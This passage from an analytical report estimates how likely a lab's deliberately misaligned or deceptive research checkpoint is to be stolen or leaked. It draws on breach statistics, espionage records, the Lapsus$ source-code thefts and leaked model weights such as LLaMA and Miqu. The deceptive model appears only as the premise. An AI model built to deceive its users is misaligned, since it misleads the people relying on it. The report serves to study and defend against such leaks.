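The 2026 Verizon report, which counts breaches of every kind, attributes 88% of them to outsiders and 12% to insiders, according to *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Positive Technologies. Of those insiders, 75% were ordinary users, 19% were system administrators and 4.1% were developers. Developers therefore appear in about 0.5% of all breaches (12% × 4.1%), which would be roughly 110 of the some 22,000 breaches in Verizon's sample.

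The 12% figure includes both malicious acts and mistakes by internal actors. It would count an engineer who sells a checkpoint and an engineer who leaves one in a public folder, although only the first commits insider theft. Readers can use the figure to estimate the chance of a leak by either route, but for theft alone it is only an upper bound on the insider share of recorded breaches.

The job categories don't show which employees are more likely to cause a breach, because Verizon's contributors supply records of breaches, not staff lists. Developers' 4.1% would suggest unusual honesty if they made up a tenth of the workforce at the affected firms, but unusual dishonesty or carelessness if they made up a hundredth. It is also unclear which category covers machine-learning researchers, since an analyst could code the same person as a developer or an ordinary user.

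The Cyentia Institute puts the yearly chance of an incident in the information sector at 8.4%. Of that sector's incidents in Verizon's sample, 65% were breaches, and 12% of breaches in all industries involved insiders. Multiplying these figures gives an organisation in the sector about a 0.7% chance of an insider breach each year. This happens to equal the earlier estimate for the theft of secrets by anybody, but it covers different events, including an employee emailing a customer's details to the wrong address. The rate of deliberate theft of valuable research must be much lower.

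In IRIS 2025, the Cyentia Institute reports that insider misuse has declined markedly as a share of recorded incidents since 2008, and never ranks it higher than fourth among incident types. The institute suggests that thieves now prefer remote methods, which they can use against many victims at once, and that encryption has made hands-on theft harder.

But the number of insider thefts may have stayed constant or risen while their share of incidents fell, because total incidents grew from about 450 a quarter to about 3,000. The number of insider cases would have fallen only if their share had dropped below 15% of its starting value (450 ÷ 3,000). If, for example, insiders caused 10% of incidents at the start and 2% at the end, recorded cases would have risen from 45 to 60 a quarter.

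Many of these cases appear to have been minor. The median recorded loss from accidental disclosures and insider misuse combined fell from about $150,000 in 2008 to $6,900 in 2024. The Cyentia Institute suggests that disclosure laws have brought many small incidents into the public record. Because the database contains so many small privacy violations, it is a poor source for estimating how often engineers steal their employers' most valuable files.

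### Surveys from companies that sell protection

Security vendors publish figures on insiders, based on surveys of companies or data from their monitoring products. The best-known survey is the Ponemon Institute's long-running series on the cost of insider incidents. Sellers of insider-risk products have sponsored it, and they benefit if readers believe the problem is large and expensive.

The study design limits the use of the Ponemon figures more than the sponsor's commercial interest does, and that interest doesn't make the figures false. The researchers sampled only organisations that had already suffered at least one significant insider incident. The averages therefore leave out unaffected organisations, as the Cyentia Institute's database does, and most organisations are unaffected when an event is rare.

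Product data comes from monitoring software, which can count every time an employee moves a file to a personal account and divide the total by the number of employees it watches. But most of the events it flags may be people sending themselves a presentation to finish at home, so the rate of suspicious transfers per employee could be thousands of times higher than the rate of theft. Companies that buy the software may also differ from other companies in how worried they are or how much they have to lose.

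Vendors also repeat one another's evidence and CERT's. Cyderes' *Insider Threat Profiles*, a blog post from a security services vendor, says that most insiders stole something within 30 days of resignation, and credits CERT. Finding this claim on several vendors' sites isn't independent support for the 30-day pattern, because the claim rests on the same group of court cases each time. The post also explains that the window covers the 30 days before and the 30 days after departure, which makes the pattern less striking than "within 30 days" suggests.

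The same post reports CERT's findings on motive, which are relevant to deliberately misaligned models. About a third of the thieves wanted to start their own business and 40% were moving to a competitor, while very few planned to sell what they took. A checkpoint trained to deceive its users has little value for a competing product. A rate taken from commercial theft therefore includes many thieves who would probably have left such a checkpoint alone, unless it contained a valuable underlying model.

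### Spies and clearance holders

Studies of espionage come closest to having a known denominator. The US government grants every security clearance, so in principle it can count the people who hold one. The US Department of Defense's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has kept a database on American spies since 1987, mostly from open sources. The database held 173 people when *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) analysed it, and 209 by the next report.

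*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) groups 209 Americans by when they began spying. Sixty-seven began between 1990 and 2015, about 2.6 a year. As a rough illustration, if four million people held clearances throughout those 26 years, they would have accumulated 104 million person-years, or about 1.6 million for each new spy. At that rate, a lab where 200 people had access to a checkpoint would have about a 0.013% chance of an insider theft each year.

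The numerator and the denominator don't quite match, because the count of spies includes people without a clearance, who are not among the four million. Herbig reports that they make up a growing proportion of offenders. She also counts attempts, and a quarter of the 67 were caught before they could pass anything on. About 22% did something other than classic espionage, such as leaking to the press, breaking export controls or stealing trade secrets for a foreign government. Removing all these people would lower the rate.

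Other errors, which are probably larger, make the estimated rate too low. The database contains only spies whom the authorities identified. John Walker, the navy radioman whose arrest in 1985 led to PERSEREC's creation, had been spying for 20 years, and a count from the middle of his career would have missed him. Many clearance holders also never handle anything that a foreign government would pay for. If only one in a hundred does, and nearly all the spies come from that group, the group's rate is a hundred times higher, or about one per 16,000 person-years.

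Clearance holders are also not much like the staff of an AI company. The government investigates them before granting access, and they risk long prison sentences, although Herbig finds that sentences have become shorter. Most AI researchers have had no comparable vetting, but most have probably never been approached by a foreign intelligence service.

Herbig's findings on motive differ from CERT's. Money was a motive for only 28% of the recent offenders, and 68% received no payment. Divided loyalties came second at 22%, and some offenders wanted recognition or had a grievance against their employer. A researcher who thinks a lab is hiding something dangerous might publish a misaligned checkpoint for similar reasons, even though no competitor wants it, and looking only at commercial cases would almost entirely miss that possibility.

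### From a rate per person to a rate per lab

If every person with access has the same yearly rate of theft q, and N people have access, the lab's rate is

r = N × q

If the rate of insider theft were one per 10,000 person-years (an invented figure), a lab with 200 people with access would have about a 2% chance of a theft each year and a 9.5% chance of at least one over five years. Limiting access to 20 people would reduce those chances to 0.2% and 1%.

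Access is the easiest part of the formula for a lab to control. A lab can count the people who can open a checkpoint and remove access for those who don't need it, but it can't measure their honesty. The calculation is only as reliable as the estimate of q, and the evidence on q is very poor. The spy figures gave a rate of one per 1.6 million person-years on one assumption and one per 16,000 on another, and CERT's files are consistent with almost any value.

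Recent cases at AI companies can make q look too high if the group is chosen because it contained a theft. Li, for example, worked at xAI for about 17 months. If all of the first 20 engineers stayed throughout that period, they accumulated about 29 person-years, and one alleged theft among them gives a rate of 3.5% per person per year. That is 350 times the invented rate, and it implies about a 50% chance of a theft each year among 20 such people. A fair calculation would include the early engineers at every comparable company, most of which have never accused anyone of theft.

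### Does risk rise in step with headcount?

The risk falls tenfold, from 2% to 0.2%, only if the 20 people who keep access are as likely to steal as the 180 who lose it. In practice a lab keeps access for those who work on the model most closely, and CERT's finding that thieves take what they work on suggests that these people pose the most risk. If each of the 20 is five times as likely to steal as each of the others, and the total risk is still 2%, the 20 account for about 0.7 percentage points of it. Removing access for the other 180 then reduces the risk by a factor of less than three. If the 180 are the riskier group, perhaps because they include short-term contractors, the risk falls by more than a factor of ten.

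Recruitment is another reason to expect a smaller fall in risk. Among Herbig's recent offenders, 40% were recruits, and a foreign intelligence service had recruited 60% of those, or 24% of the total. An intelligence service that wants a particular checkpoint will still try to recruit someone even if only 20 people can reach it. In the worst case, recruiting one of the 20 is as easy as recruiting one of the 200, so this 24% of the risk doesn't fall at all and the yearly chance is about 0.6%. This is probably too pessimistic, since recruiters have fewer people to approach and the lab can get to know 20 people much better than 200.

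There is little direct evidence on headcount, but the Cyentia Institute's revenue figures allow a rough test of whether incidents rise in proportion to firm size. Its index of incidents relative to the number of firms is 0.53, 2.1, 7.2, 32, 77 and 620 for six revenue bands in ascending order, most of which span a tenfold range. If incidents rose in proportion to revenue, each step would multiply the index by about ten. The actual multiples range from 2.4 to 8.1, with a geometric mean of 4.1. In 2009 the mean was about 6.8, which is closer to ten but still below it.

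If the same relationship held for access, a tenfold cut would produce a fourfold fall, from 2% to 0.5%. The analogy is loose, because most of these incidents involve outsiders and revenue is not a count of people with access. Comparing large firms with small ones also can't show what happens when one firm removes people's permissions. The analogy is still a reason not to assume proportional scaling.

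| Assumption when access falls from 200 people to 20 | Yearly chance of theft after the cut |
|---|---|
| Everyone is equally likely to steal | 0.2% |
| Those who keep access are five times as likely to steal as the rest | 0.7% |
| Those who lose access are five times as likely to steal as the rest | 0.04% |
| Foreign recruiters cause 24% of the risk and simply switch targets | 0.6% |
| A tenfold cut reduces risk by a factor of 4.1, as with revenue | 0.5% |

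If thefts cluster around departures, as CERT's cases suggest, the number of people who leave each year may be a better measure of exposure than the number who have access. Suppose a lab cuts access from 200 people with 5% annual turnover to a team of 20 with 25% turnover. Departures among people with access would fall from ten a year to five, so by that measure the tenfold cut in access would only halve the risk. This could easily happen at a fast-growing AI lab, whose researchers receive frequent offers from competitors.

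Limiting access reduces the chance of insider theft even under the least favourable of these assumptions. The size of the reduction is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and the theft rate per person is uncertain by a factor of at least a hundred. A lab can therefore be much more confident that limiting access will help than that its remaining risk is small.

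## Thefts of source code: Lapsus$ and a count across companies

Proprietary source code, the text from which a company builds its software, resembles a checkpoint more closely than most things an intruder or a departing employee might take. Both are expensive to produce, and the owner can't take back a stolen copy. Companies have guarded code for much longer than model weights, so there are many more recorded losses of code. The best-documented group of thefts was carried out by Lapsus$, a gang that investigators believe consisted mostly of teenagers.

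### The Lapsus$ campaign

The fullest account of the Lapsus$ attacks is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The Board was a US government panel of officials and outside security experts. It heard from nearly 40 organisations and individuals for the review and drew on about 130 public sources. Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members in April 2022, mainly in the UK and Brazil, and the Board received no evidence that a government was behind the group. The group relied on well-known tools and got into companies mostly by obtaining the logins of employees and suppliers.

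Two members of Lapsus$ came before an English court in 2023. The City of London Police say their hacking took place between August 2020 and September 2022. According to the BBC's *Lapsus$: GTA 6 hacker handed indefinite hospital order*, one of them, Arion Kurtaj, broke into Rockstar Games, the maker of *Grand Theft Auto*, while he was on bail in a hotel. The police had confiscated his laptop, so he used the hotel television, an Amazon streaming stick and a mobile phone. He then posted source code and 90 clips from an unreleased game. Rockstar told the court that recovering from the attack had cost it $5 million.

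In February and March 2022 the group announced thefts from three of the world's largest technology companies. The table gives sizes in gigabytes (GB) and terabytes (TB, or 1,000 GB).

| Company | What Lapsus$ claimed | What it published | What the company confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 1 TB | 20 GB at first, about 150 GB in all | Loss of employee credentials and some proprietary information |
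| Samsung | About 190 GB | About 190 GB | Loss of some source code for Galaxy devices |
| Microsoft | Portions of source code | About 37 GB, from more than 250 projects | One compromised account with limited access |

Nvidia's loss is the hardest to measure. ITPro's *Hacking group leaks Nvidia data following alleged ransomware attack* reports that Lapsus$ claimed to have taken more than 1 TB. The blog post *Hackers leak 190GB of alleged Samsung data, source code* (Dissent, 2022) reproduces a news report that the first archive released was only 20 GB. The Board puts the eventual total at about 150 GB. Nvidia's own statement, which appears in ITPro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands*, gives no size and doesn't mention source code, but Have I Been Pwned's *NVIDIA Data Breach*, an entry on a website that tracks stolen passwords, lists proprietary code among the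 exposed material. Estimates of the theft's size could therefore differ by a factor of fifty, depending on which figure an analyst uses.

Lapsus$ backed up its claim about Samsung by putting the whole archive online. ITPro's *Nvidia hackers leak 190GB of data allegedly stolen from Samsung* reports that more than 400 people soon downloaded it and were sharing it with others. Samsung said the breach involved no personal information about customers or employees. The archive was also thought to contain code belonging to the chip designer Qualcomm. If so, Qualcomm lost code through a break-in at another company, much as a lab could lose a checkpoint through a partner that holds a copy.

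Microsoft said its staff were already investigating the compromised account when Lapsus$ publicly boasted about the intrusion. The boast led the staff to act faster, and they cut the attackers off partway through the operation. Microsoft did not say how much code the attackers had already taken.

Published archives are much better evidence than the attackers' claims. The Board's list of thefts mixes press reports, attackers' claims and information that victims agreed to release. According to one entry, attackers took more than 10 petabytes (10 million GB) from a telecommunications company. Transferring that much data would take about three months over a connection running continuously at 10 gigabits a second, so the figure is more likely the amount of data the company stored.

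A model with 70 billion weights, like the public one from which Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, takes up about 140 GB at two bytes per weight. The published Samsung archive was larger, and a handful of young people with ordinary tools took it from a company with a large security budget. It is therefore hard to argue that only governments could steal a checkpoint of this size, although this reasoning doesn't extend to the largest frontier models.

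The campaign is much weaker evidence of how often such attacks succeed, because the Board gives no count of attempts. Ten successes in twenty attempts would imply a very different risk for a lab from ten in a thousand. The Board does report that some of the group's attempts failed and that organisations with several layers of defence resisted best. It also selected the victims it approached from those that had already disclosed an attack, and some declined to take part.

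Lapsus$ was also unusually public about its attacks. It announced them to tens of thousands of followers on the messaging service Telegram and let the followers vote on whom to attack next. An equally skilled group that wanted less attention would have left far fewer cases to count.

### Code as leverage

Lapsus$ used much of what it stole to pressure the owners. According to the Board, attackers threatened to release Nvidia's data unless the company removed a restriction that made its graphics cards worse at mining cryptocurrency. When that failed, they offered to sell a way around it for $1 million. ITPro reported that they also demanded that Nvidia permanently publish the code of its graphics drivers. Kurtaj told Rockstar he would start releasing source code if the company did not contact him within 24 hours.

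It is unclear whether Lapsus$ made money from ransoms or from selling stolen data. The FBI told the Board that it had found no evidence of ransom payments to Lapsus$ and knew of no sales of stolen data, but other experts told it that some victims had paid. The BBC reports that nobody paid the $4 million that the two convicted hackers demanded after the attacks on Nvidia and the phone company BT/EE.

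Lapsus$ did not always aim to extort its victims. Microsoft found that the group sometimes published stolen data without making any demand, and ITPro could not establish that it had asked Samsung for anything. Researchers who spoke to the Board thought that the group was also motivated by notoriety, amusement and political views.

These motives matter for deliberately misaligned models. CERT's insiders mostly wanted information for a new job or business, but an extortionist does not need to use the stolen file. The threat works if the owner fears publication, and a lab that had built a deceptive model and kept it private would have good reason to. Microsoft could give the common reply that it does not rely on the secrecy of its code for security. The lab could not, because it would be relying on the secrecy of its checkpoint.

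A fair objection is that thieves of this kind might overlook a checkpoint. The Board describes some of the thefts as "smash-and-grab" attacks, in which speed mattered more than strategy and the attackers missed more valuable data. Such attackers take whatever their stolen login gives them access to, and they would have to find the checkpoint and recognise it before they could threaten anyone with it. A lab that stores checkpoints apart from its ordinary code, under nondescript names, has some protection against them, though not much against an insider.

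Theft for leverage also tends to come to light. If the victim refuses to pay, the thief has to publish some of the files to make the threat credible. Public records should therefore be much more complete for this kind of theft than for espionage.

### State intruders, insiders and mistakes

F5, a US company whose BIG-IP products manage and protect traffic to websites and applications, is a recent victim of state intruders. In a regulatory filing, F5 said the intruder had kept long-term access to its systems, including the one on which it develops BIG-IP, and had taken portions of the source code. The intruder also took information about flaws F5 had not yet disclosed. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025), F5 discovered the intrusion on 9 August 2025 and disclosed it on 15 October. A count of source-code thefts made that September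 would therefore have omitted it.

The likely purpose of this theft applies poorly to research checkpoints. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that the stolen code gave the intruder "a technical advantage to exploit F5 devices and software" (The Hacker News' *F5 Breach Exposes BIG-IP Source Code* (2025)), which is useful to a spy because government departments run F5's products. Nobody runs a deliberately misaligned research model in a government network, so a state would need another reason to steal one, such as learning how the lab trains its models.

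Microsoft's 2024 case shows that a breach first reported as an email theft can later prove to involve source code. In January, Microsoft (2024) reported that Russian state hackers had broken into some of its corporate email accounts, beginning in late November 2023. It had no evidence then that they had reached any source code. About seven weeks later, in March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the hackers were using information from the stolen emails to get further in, and that they had accessed some of its source-code repositories, where programmers keep the code for each project. Microsoft also said in the March statement, a copy of which Dissent (2024) posted in *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard*, that it had found no evidence that the customer-facing systems it hosts had been compromised. It did not confirm in that statement that the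 hackers had copied any code.

The table sets these two cases beside three that reached the public by other routes.

| Route | Company and year of disclosure | What happened | What the company confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State intrusion | F5, 2025 | Intruders took part of the BIG-IP code and details of unfixed flaws | The theft |
| State intrusion | Microsoft, 2024 | Intruders reached some code repositories | Access to the repositories |
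| Insider or former employee | Yandex, 2023 | Someone published about 45 GB of the Russian search company's code | That code from an internal repository was online; it denied a hack and blamed a former employee |
| Misconfiguration | Twitch, 2021 | Someone published about 125 GB from Amazon's video-streaming service | That an error in a server change had exposed the data |
| Release by mistake | Mercedes-Benz, 2024 | An employee's access key, left on a public website, opened internal code to anyone who found it | That human error had made internal code public |

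F5, Yandex and Twitch clearly had leaks, but not all of these cases are certain. Mercedes-Benz left its code exposed for months, but there is no public evidence that anyone except the researchers who reported the problem used the key. A lab that finds one of its checkpoints in an open storage folder would be in the same position, and whether it counts the incident as a leak may depend on whether it kept logs of who downloaded what.

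The Yandex files also show that a copy can sit unused for a while. They dated from February 2022 and appeared online in January 2023, so for most of a year they would not have been included in a count of published leaks.

### A count across ten companies

The cases above were all chosen because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often companies lose source code. Estimating that rate requires choosing companies without regard to whether they lost anything, then looking up what happened to each. This example counts how many of the ten largest US technology companies by market value at the start of 2016 had a confirmed loss of source code between 2016 and 2025. It treats Amazon as a technology company and leaves out the payment networks Visa and Mastercard.

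The count includes a company if it or a subsidiary acknowledged that an outsider or an unauthorised insider had obtained a substantial part of a product's source code.

| Company | Source-code losses, 2016–2025 | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Code that starts up the iPhone appeared online in 2018 | Yes |
| Alphabet | None known; Linwei Ding took documents about chips and software | No |
| Microsoft | Windows code appeared online in 2017; intruders reached other code in 2020–21, 2022 and 2024 | Yes |
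| Amazon | Code from its subsidiary Twitch appeared online in 2021 | Yes |
| Facebook (now Meta) | None known; its 2023 leak was of model weights | No |
| Intel | Code for the software built into its hardware appeared online in 2020 and 2022 | Yes |
| Cisco | Files from a site for customers appeared online in 2024, a few of them not meant for release | Borderline |
| Oracle | None known | No |
| IBM | None known; a former engineer who pleaded guilty in 2017 took code before 2016 | No |
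| Qualcomm | Its code may be in the Samsung archive | Unconfirmed |

Four of the ten companies count. Converting that ten-year share into a yearly rate gives

r = −ln(1 − 4/10) / 10 ≈ 0.051

or about 5% per company per year, which corresponds to a 23% chance of at least one loss in five years. By coincidence, this is almost the invented rate of 0.05 used earlier to explain the formula. It should be read as an illustration of the method, because ten companies are too few for anything firmer and a more thorough search of the record might change the count.

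The small number of companies alone makes the estimate uncertain. Four companies had a loss, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 74% for the true ten-year share. This corresponds to a yearly rate of 1.3% to 13% and a five-year chance of 6% to 49%.

That interval takes the count of four for granted, and the count itself depends on some debatable choices.

| Choice | Companies with a loss | Yearly rate | Five-year chance |
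|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 of 10 | 5.1% | 23% |
| Leave out subsidiaries, so that Amazon drops out | 3 of 10 | 3.6% | 16% |
| Also leave out code that leaked through partners, so that Intel drops out | 2 of 10 | 2.2% | 11% |
| Accept the doubtful cases of Cisco and Qualcomm | 6 of 10 | 9.2% | 37% |

The count also depends on which companies are classed as technology companies. The standard stock-market classification in 2016 put Amazon in retail, and Visa and Mastercard in information technology. An analyst who followed it would replace Amazon and Qualcomm with Visa and Mastercard, neither of which has a known source-code loss, and would find such losses at three of the ten companies.

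The date of the list also matters. Nvidia was far too small to make the list in 2016. A panel drawn up at the end of 2025 would include it, and would project some of the attention that comes with Nvidia's present size onto years when it was a much less obvious target. Fixing the list at the start of the period avoids this. Ending the period in 2025 leaves out the code stolen in 2026 from GitHub, which Microsoft owns, but Microsoft is already in the count.

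The panel's rate is several times the 0.7% a year that came from combining the Cyentia Institute's incident probability with Verizon's share for secrets. Much of the difference is due to the size of the panel's companies. For firms with revenue of $10 billion to $100 billion, the same multiplication gives 1.9% a year (23% × 65% × 13%), and for those above $100 billion it gives 2.7%. Both figures lie inside the panel's interval. This rough agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the two methods count different things: the panel includes insiders and mistakes but excludes secrets other than code.

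Hidden thefts probably make the true rate higher. Apple, Twitch and Intel acknowledged their losses only after the code had appeared online. Only Microsoft disclosed intrusions into its code that had not led to a public leak. Either state hackers target Microsoft much more than Oracle or Cisco, or other companies have had similar intrusions that they did not notice or announce. If half of all losses are missing from the public record, the true rate is about 10% a year.

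The formula assumes that losses happen independently, and a gang that attacks several companies in a month violates that assumption. This does not matter here, because the count of companies that lost code would still be four without Lapsus$. Microsoft is the only company in the panel with a confirmed code loss to the gang, and it had three other losses in the decade.

### Starting from a list of victims

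Choosing the companies from a list of Lapsus$ victims instead shows the purpose of the rule. *Member of Lapsus$ gang sentenced to an indefinite hospital order* (Paganini, 2023) names eight companies that the group compromised: Nvidia, Samsung, Ubisoft, Mercado Libre, Vodafone, Microsoft, Okta and Globant. They look like a reasonable cross-section of the technology business, since they include chips, phones, games, online shopping and login services and come from several continents.

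At least six of these companies lost code during the same decade. Samsung and Microsoft lost code in the thefts described above, and Nvidia's losses included proprietary code. Mercado Libre, an Argentine online marketplace, and Globant, a software contractor, each acknowledged in March 2022 that someone had accessed part of its source code. Okta, which manages logins for other companies, reported in December 2022 that an intruder had copied code from its repositories. Neither Ubisoft nor Vodafone confirmed losing code to Lapsus$.

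Six out of eight is 75% over ten years, or a yearly rate of 14%. The five-year chance is 50%, more than twice the figure for the first panel. The only difference between the panels is how the companies were selected.

The error grows if the analyst also chooses the period because of the thefts. All six companies had a loss in 2022, so an analyst who counted only that year would find the same 75% share in one year instead of ten. The formula would then give a rate of 1.4 losses per company per year, about 27 times the rate from the first panel. At that rate, a company would be almost certain to lose code within five years. If the list contained only companies with confirmed losses, the share would be 100% and the formula would give an infinite rate.

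People who form an impression from famous cases unintentionally do something close to this calculation. Nvidia, Samsung, Twitch and Yandex come to mind because their code leaked. Companies of the same size and type that kept their code secure throughout the decade made no headlines, and few people could name them. An argument about AI labs that starts with "even Microsoft lost its source code" has the same flaw, since the speaker would not have mentioned Microsoft if its code hadn't been stolen.

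Picking the largest companies by a mechanical rule still leaves some bias, because these firms attract more attackers and their incidents get more press coverage. But readers know how the companies were chosen and can adjust for the bias.

### What counts as one loss

In the panel, a company counts once, however many times it lost code. Counting each loss separately gives one for Apple, one for Amazon, two for Intel and four for Microsoft, a total of eight in 100 company-years. That is a rate of 8% a year, or a 33% chance that a company has at least one loss in five years.

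This average describes none of the companies well. Microsoft had four events in ten years, a rate of 40% a year, while the other nine companies had four between them in 90 company-years, a rate of 4.4%. The chance of at least one event in five years is 20% for each of the nine and 86% for Microsoft. Microsoft may really be that exposed, given how many governments use its products. It may also be more open than its peers about the breaches it finds.

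The amount of code that must be lost for a case to count makes an even larger difference. If a single proprietary file is enough, all ten companies have almost certainly lost that much many times, since employees regularly paste code into outside services. The share is then 100%, and calculating a rate would require counting every such event, which nobody does. If only a company's entire code base is enough, none of the ten qualifies, as far as anyone knows. The Twitch archive reportedly held most of the site's code, but Twitch is a small part of Amazon.

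Finding no events in 100 company-years is compatible with any rate below 3% a year. At 3%, the expected number of events is 3, and the chance of seeing none is exp(−3), or 5%, so a higher rate would make the result surprising.

| What counts as one loss | Count in the panel | Yearly rate per company | Five-year chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any file of code | Probably all ten, many times | Unknown, very high | Near 100% |
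| A substantial part of a product's code, once per company | 4 of 10 companies | 5.1% | 23% |
| A substantial part of a product's code, every event | 8 in 100 company-years | 8% | 33% |
| The entire code base | None | Below about 3% | Below about 14% |

A checkpoint doesn't fully match any of these rows. Like a repository, it is a single item that a lab can lose without losing anything else, but a thief needs nearly all of it. When Microsoft's staff interrupted Lapsus$, the code already taken was still readable. A thief interrupted halfway through copying a checkpoint has half the layers of a model, which won't run as it is. Some events that count as source-code losses would therefore have been failed thefts if the target had been a large checkpoint. This distinction hardly matters for an adapter, which a thief can copy in moments.

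A company is also much more likely to lose some code than to lose a particular piece of it. Lapsus$ published code from about 250 Microsoft projects. If a company has 10,000 projects (an invented figure) and a typical theft takes 250 of them at random, each project has a 2.5% chance of being taken in a given theft. At 0.051 thefts a year, the chance of losing one specific project is about 0.13% a year, or 0.6% over five years, compared with a 23% chance of losing some code over the same five years. The lower figure is the relevant one for a lab whose misaligned checkpoint is one obscure file among thousands.

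The random figure assumes that thieves do not choose what to take, but a thief may be looking for the checkpoint. A lab that publishes papers about a deceptive model it has built reveals that the model exists. In the worst case, every thief who gets in takes that file first. The chance of losing it then equals the chance of any theft, which is about forty times the random figure, before allowing for how well the lab guards the file.

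## Leaked model weights and break-ins at AI developers

Source-code theft is only a proxy for the loss of a model's weights. The weights of three withheld models have become public since 2022, and in October 2026 intruders accessed some customers' weights at a company that runs models for other businesses. Other break-ins at AI companies exposed code, passwords or customer data without any reported loss of weights.

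### Three models that became public

NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-written stories and AI-generated pictures, had its image generator stolen in October 2022. A copy of Wikipedia's article on the company at iiab.live dates the breach to 6 October and mentions only source code. The evidence that the model was also taken is a takedown notice to the code-hosting site GitHub, in which NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, complained that a user was "distributing our model and development code". NovelAI said that someone had broken into its GitHub account and other repositories. Customers used the model through a website and never received the weights, so this was a theft from the developer's own systems. NovelAI had built the generator on Stable Diffusion, a public model with about one billion weights, so a copy would take up only a few gigabytes.

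On 3 March 2023, about a week after Meta began taking requests for its LLaMA language models, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports. Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop. The link used BitTorrent, in which people who download a file also share it with others, so Meta could not stop the spread by having one website remove the files. *Runaway LLaMA* lists four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, they total about 236 GB, more than Lapsus$ published from Samsung. When Vice asked about the leak, Meta did not deny it and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. Meta has never said publicly who posted the link.

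The third case began on about 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face. People who tried it suspected it came from Mistral, because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and performed unusually well. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this. VentureBeat quotes him blaming an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer for leaking an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. In early tests reported by The Decoder, the leaked model mostly equalled or beat the strongest model Mistral had published.

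The Miqu files were quantised, meaning that they stored each weight less precisely. At four bits per weight, 70 billion weights take up 35 GB, compared with 140 GB at 16 bits. Quantising a model usually reduces its quality, but other users soon converted the files to the ordinary format, and one researcher described the result as good. A thief therefore doesn't always need the full-precision file. Mistral had also watermarked its copy. This didn't prevent the leak, but a watermark can help a developer work out whose copy was leaked. Mensch seems not to have minded much, as he commented under the upload that the poster "might consider attribution".

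| Model | Route | Weights and approximate size | Who had the weights | How the developer confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI image generator, 2022 | Break-in to the developer's repositories | About 1 billion; a few GB | NovelAI | A takedown notice naming the model |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Probably an approved recipient | 7 to 65 billion; 236 GB for all four | Meta and the researchers it approved | It did not deny the leak |
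| Miqu, 2024 | An employee of a customer | 70 billion; 35 GB at four bits per weight | Mistral and a few early customers | A public statement by its chief executive |

### Did most copies leave through recipients?

The Miqu leak came from someone to whom the developer had given the weights, and the LLaMA leak probably did too. Hundreds of outsiders could apply for a copy of LLaMA, and the files appeared within days, but a theft from Meta's servers would have looked the same to the public. None of the three leaked models is known to have been taken from a leading developer's restricted servers.

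Two of the three leaks came through recipients, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for recipients' true share runs from 9% to 99%. The count also includes only leaks that ended in publication. Since espionage mostly stays secret, recipients' share of all leaks is probably smaller than their share of known leaks.

Neither Meta nor Mistral was guarding its model closely. Meta intended outsiders to have LLaMA, and Mensch described Miqu as a model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". The two cases are good evidence about what happens to weights that a lab hands out, but not about a checkpoint that never leaves the lab.

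For a lab that does share, the number of recipients matters a great deal. If each one independently has a chance s of passing on its copy, the chance that at least one of N recipients does so is

1 − (1 − s)^N

If the chance s that any one outside research group leaks the weights is 1% (an invented figure), sharing them with five groups gives a 4.9% chance of a leak, and sharing them with a hundred gives 63%. The lab can also choose five groups it knows well, which should lower s, whereas Meta could not know most of its applicants.

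LLaMA leaked about a week after Meta began taking requests for access, and Miqu leaked about four months after Mistral finished training it. If recipients tend to leak files soon after receiving them, prorating an annual leak rate would understate the risk of sharing a checkpoint briefly. A lab that shared one for a month would take on much more than a twelfth of the yearly risk.

The person who leaked Miqu was an employee misusing access, so a study of insider theft could reasonably include the case. But the employee worked for an organisation that Mistral had authorised to receive the model, so the case also counts as a leak by a recipient. An estimate that adds the rate of insider leaks to the rate of recipient leaks should count it only once.

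### Incomplete weights at Fireworks AI

A 2026 breach at Fireworks AI, a US company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, might belong beside these three cases, though no well-documented case from 2025 does. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that an intruder was using its internal credentials. It at first reported no evidence of access to customers' models, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's comparison of the company's notices. On 9 November, after outside investigators had examined the breach, the company said that the intruder had reached secrets (passwords and access keys), datasets and incomplete model weights belonging to a limited set of accounts.

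Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company's phrase as "incomplete models", which is ambiguous. The intruder may have got only some of the files that make up a model, which would make this a failed theft, or complete copies of models that customers had not finished training, which would be working checkpoints. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* drops the qualification and reports only that the breach compromised the model weights of certain customers, so an analyst working from that article would record a leak without qualification.

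Fireworks attributes the October intrusion to a criminal group that sells stolen access to AI models. To run models at someone else's expense, such a group needs a customer's access key and has no use for a copy of the weights. If its members did copy weights, they may have done so only because the files were stored alongside the keys.

A second breach, on 24 October, came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and affected more customer data, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. A lab that stores a checkpoint with one company may therefore depend on the security of another company it has never heard of.

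Whether a breach at a supplier can leak weights depends on what the supplier holds. In November 2025 an intruder broke into Mixpanel, an analytics firm that OpenAI used, but the loss was limited to names, email addresses and similar details of OpenAI's users (ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*). Verizon would count both this and the Fireworks breach as third-party involvement, although only Fireworks held any weights.

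### The May 2026 supply-chain campaign

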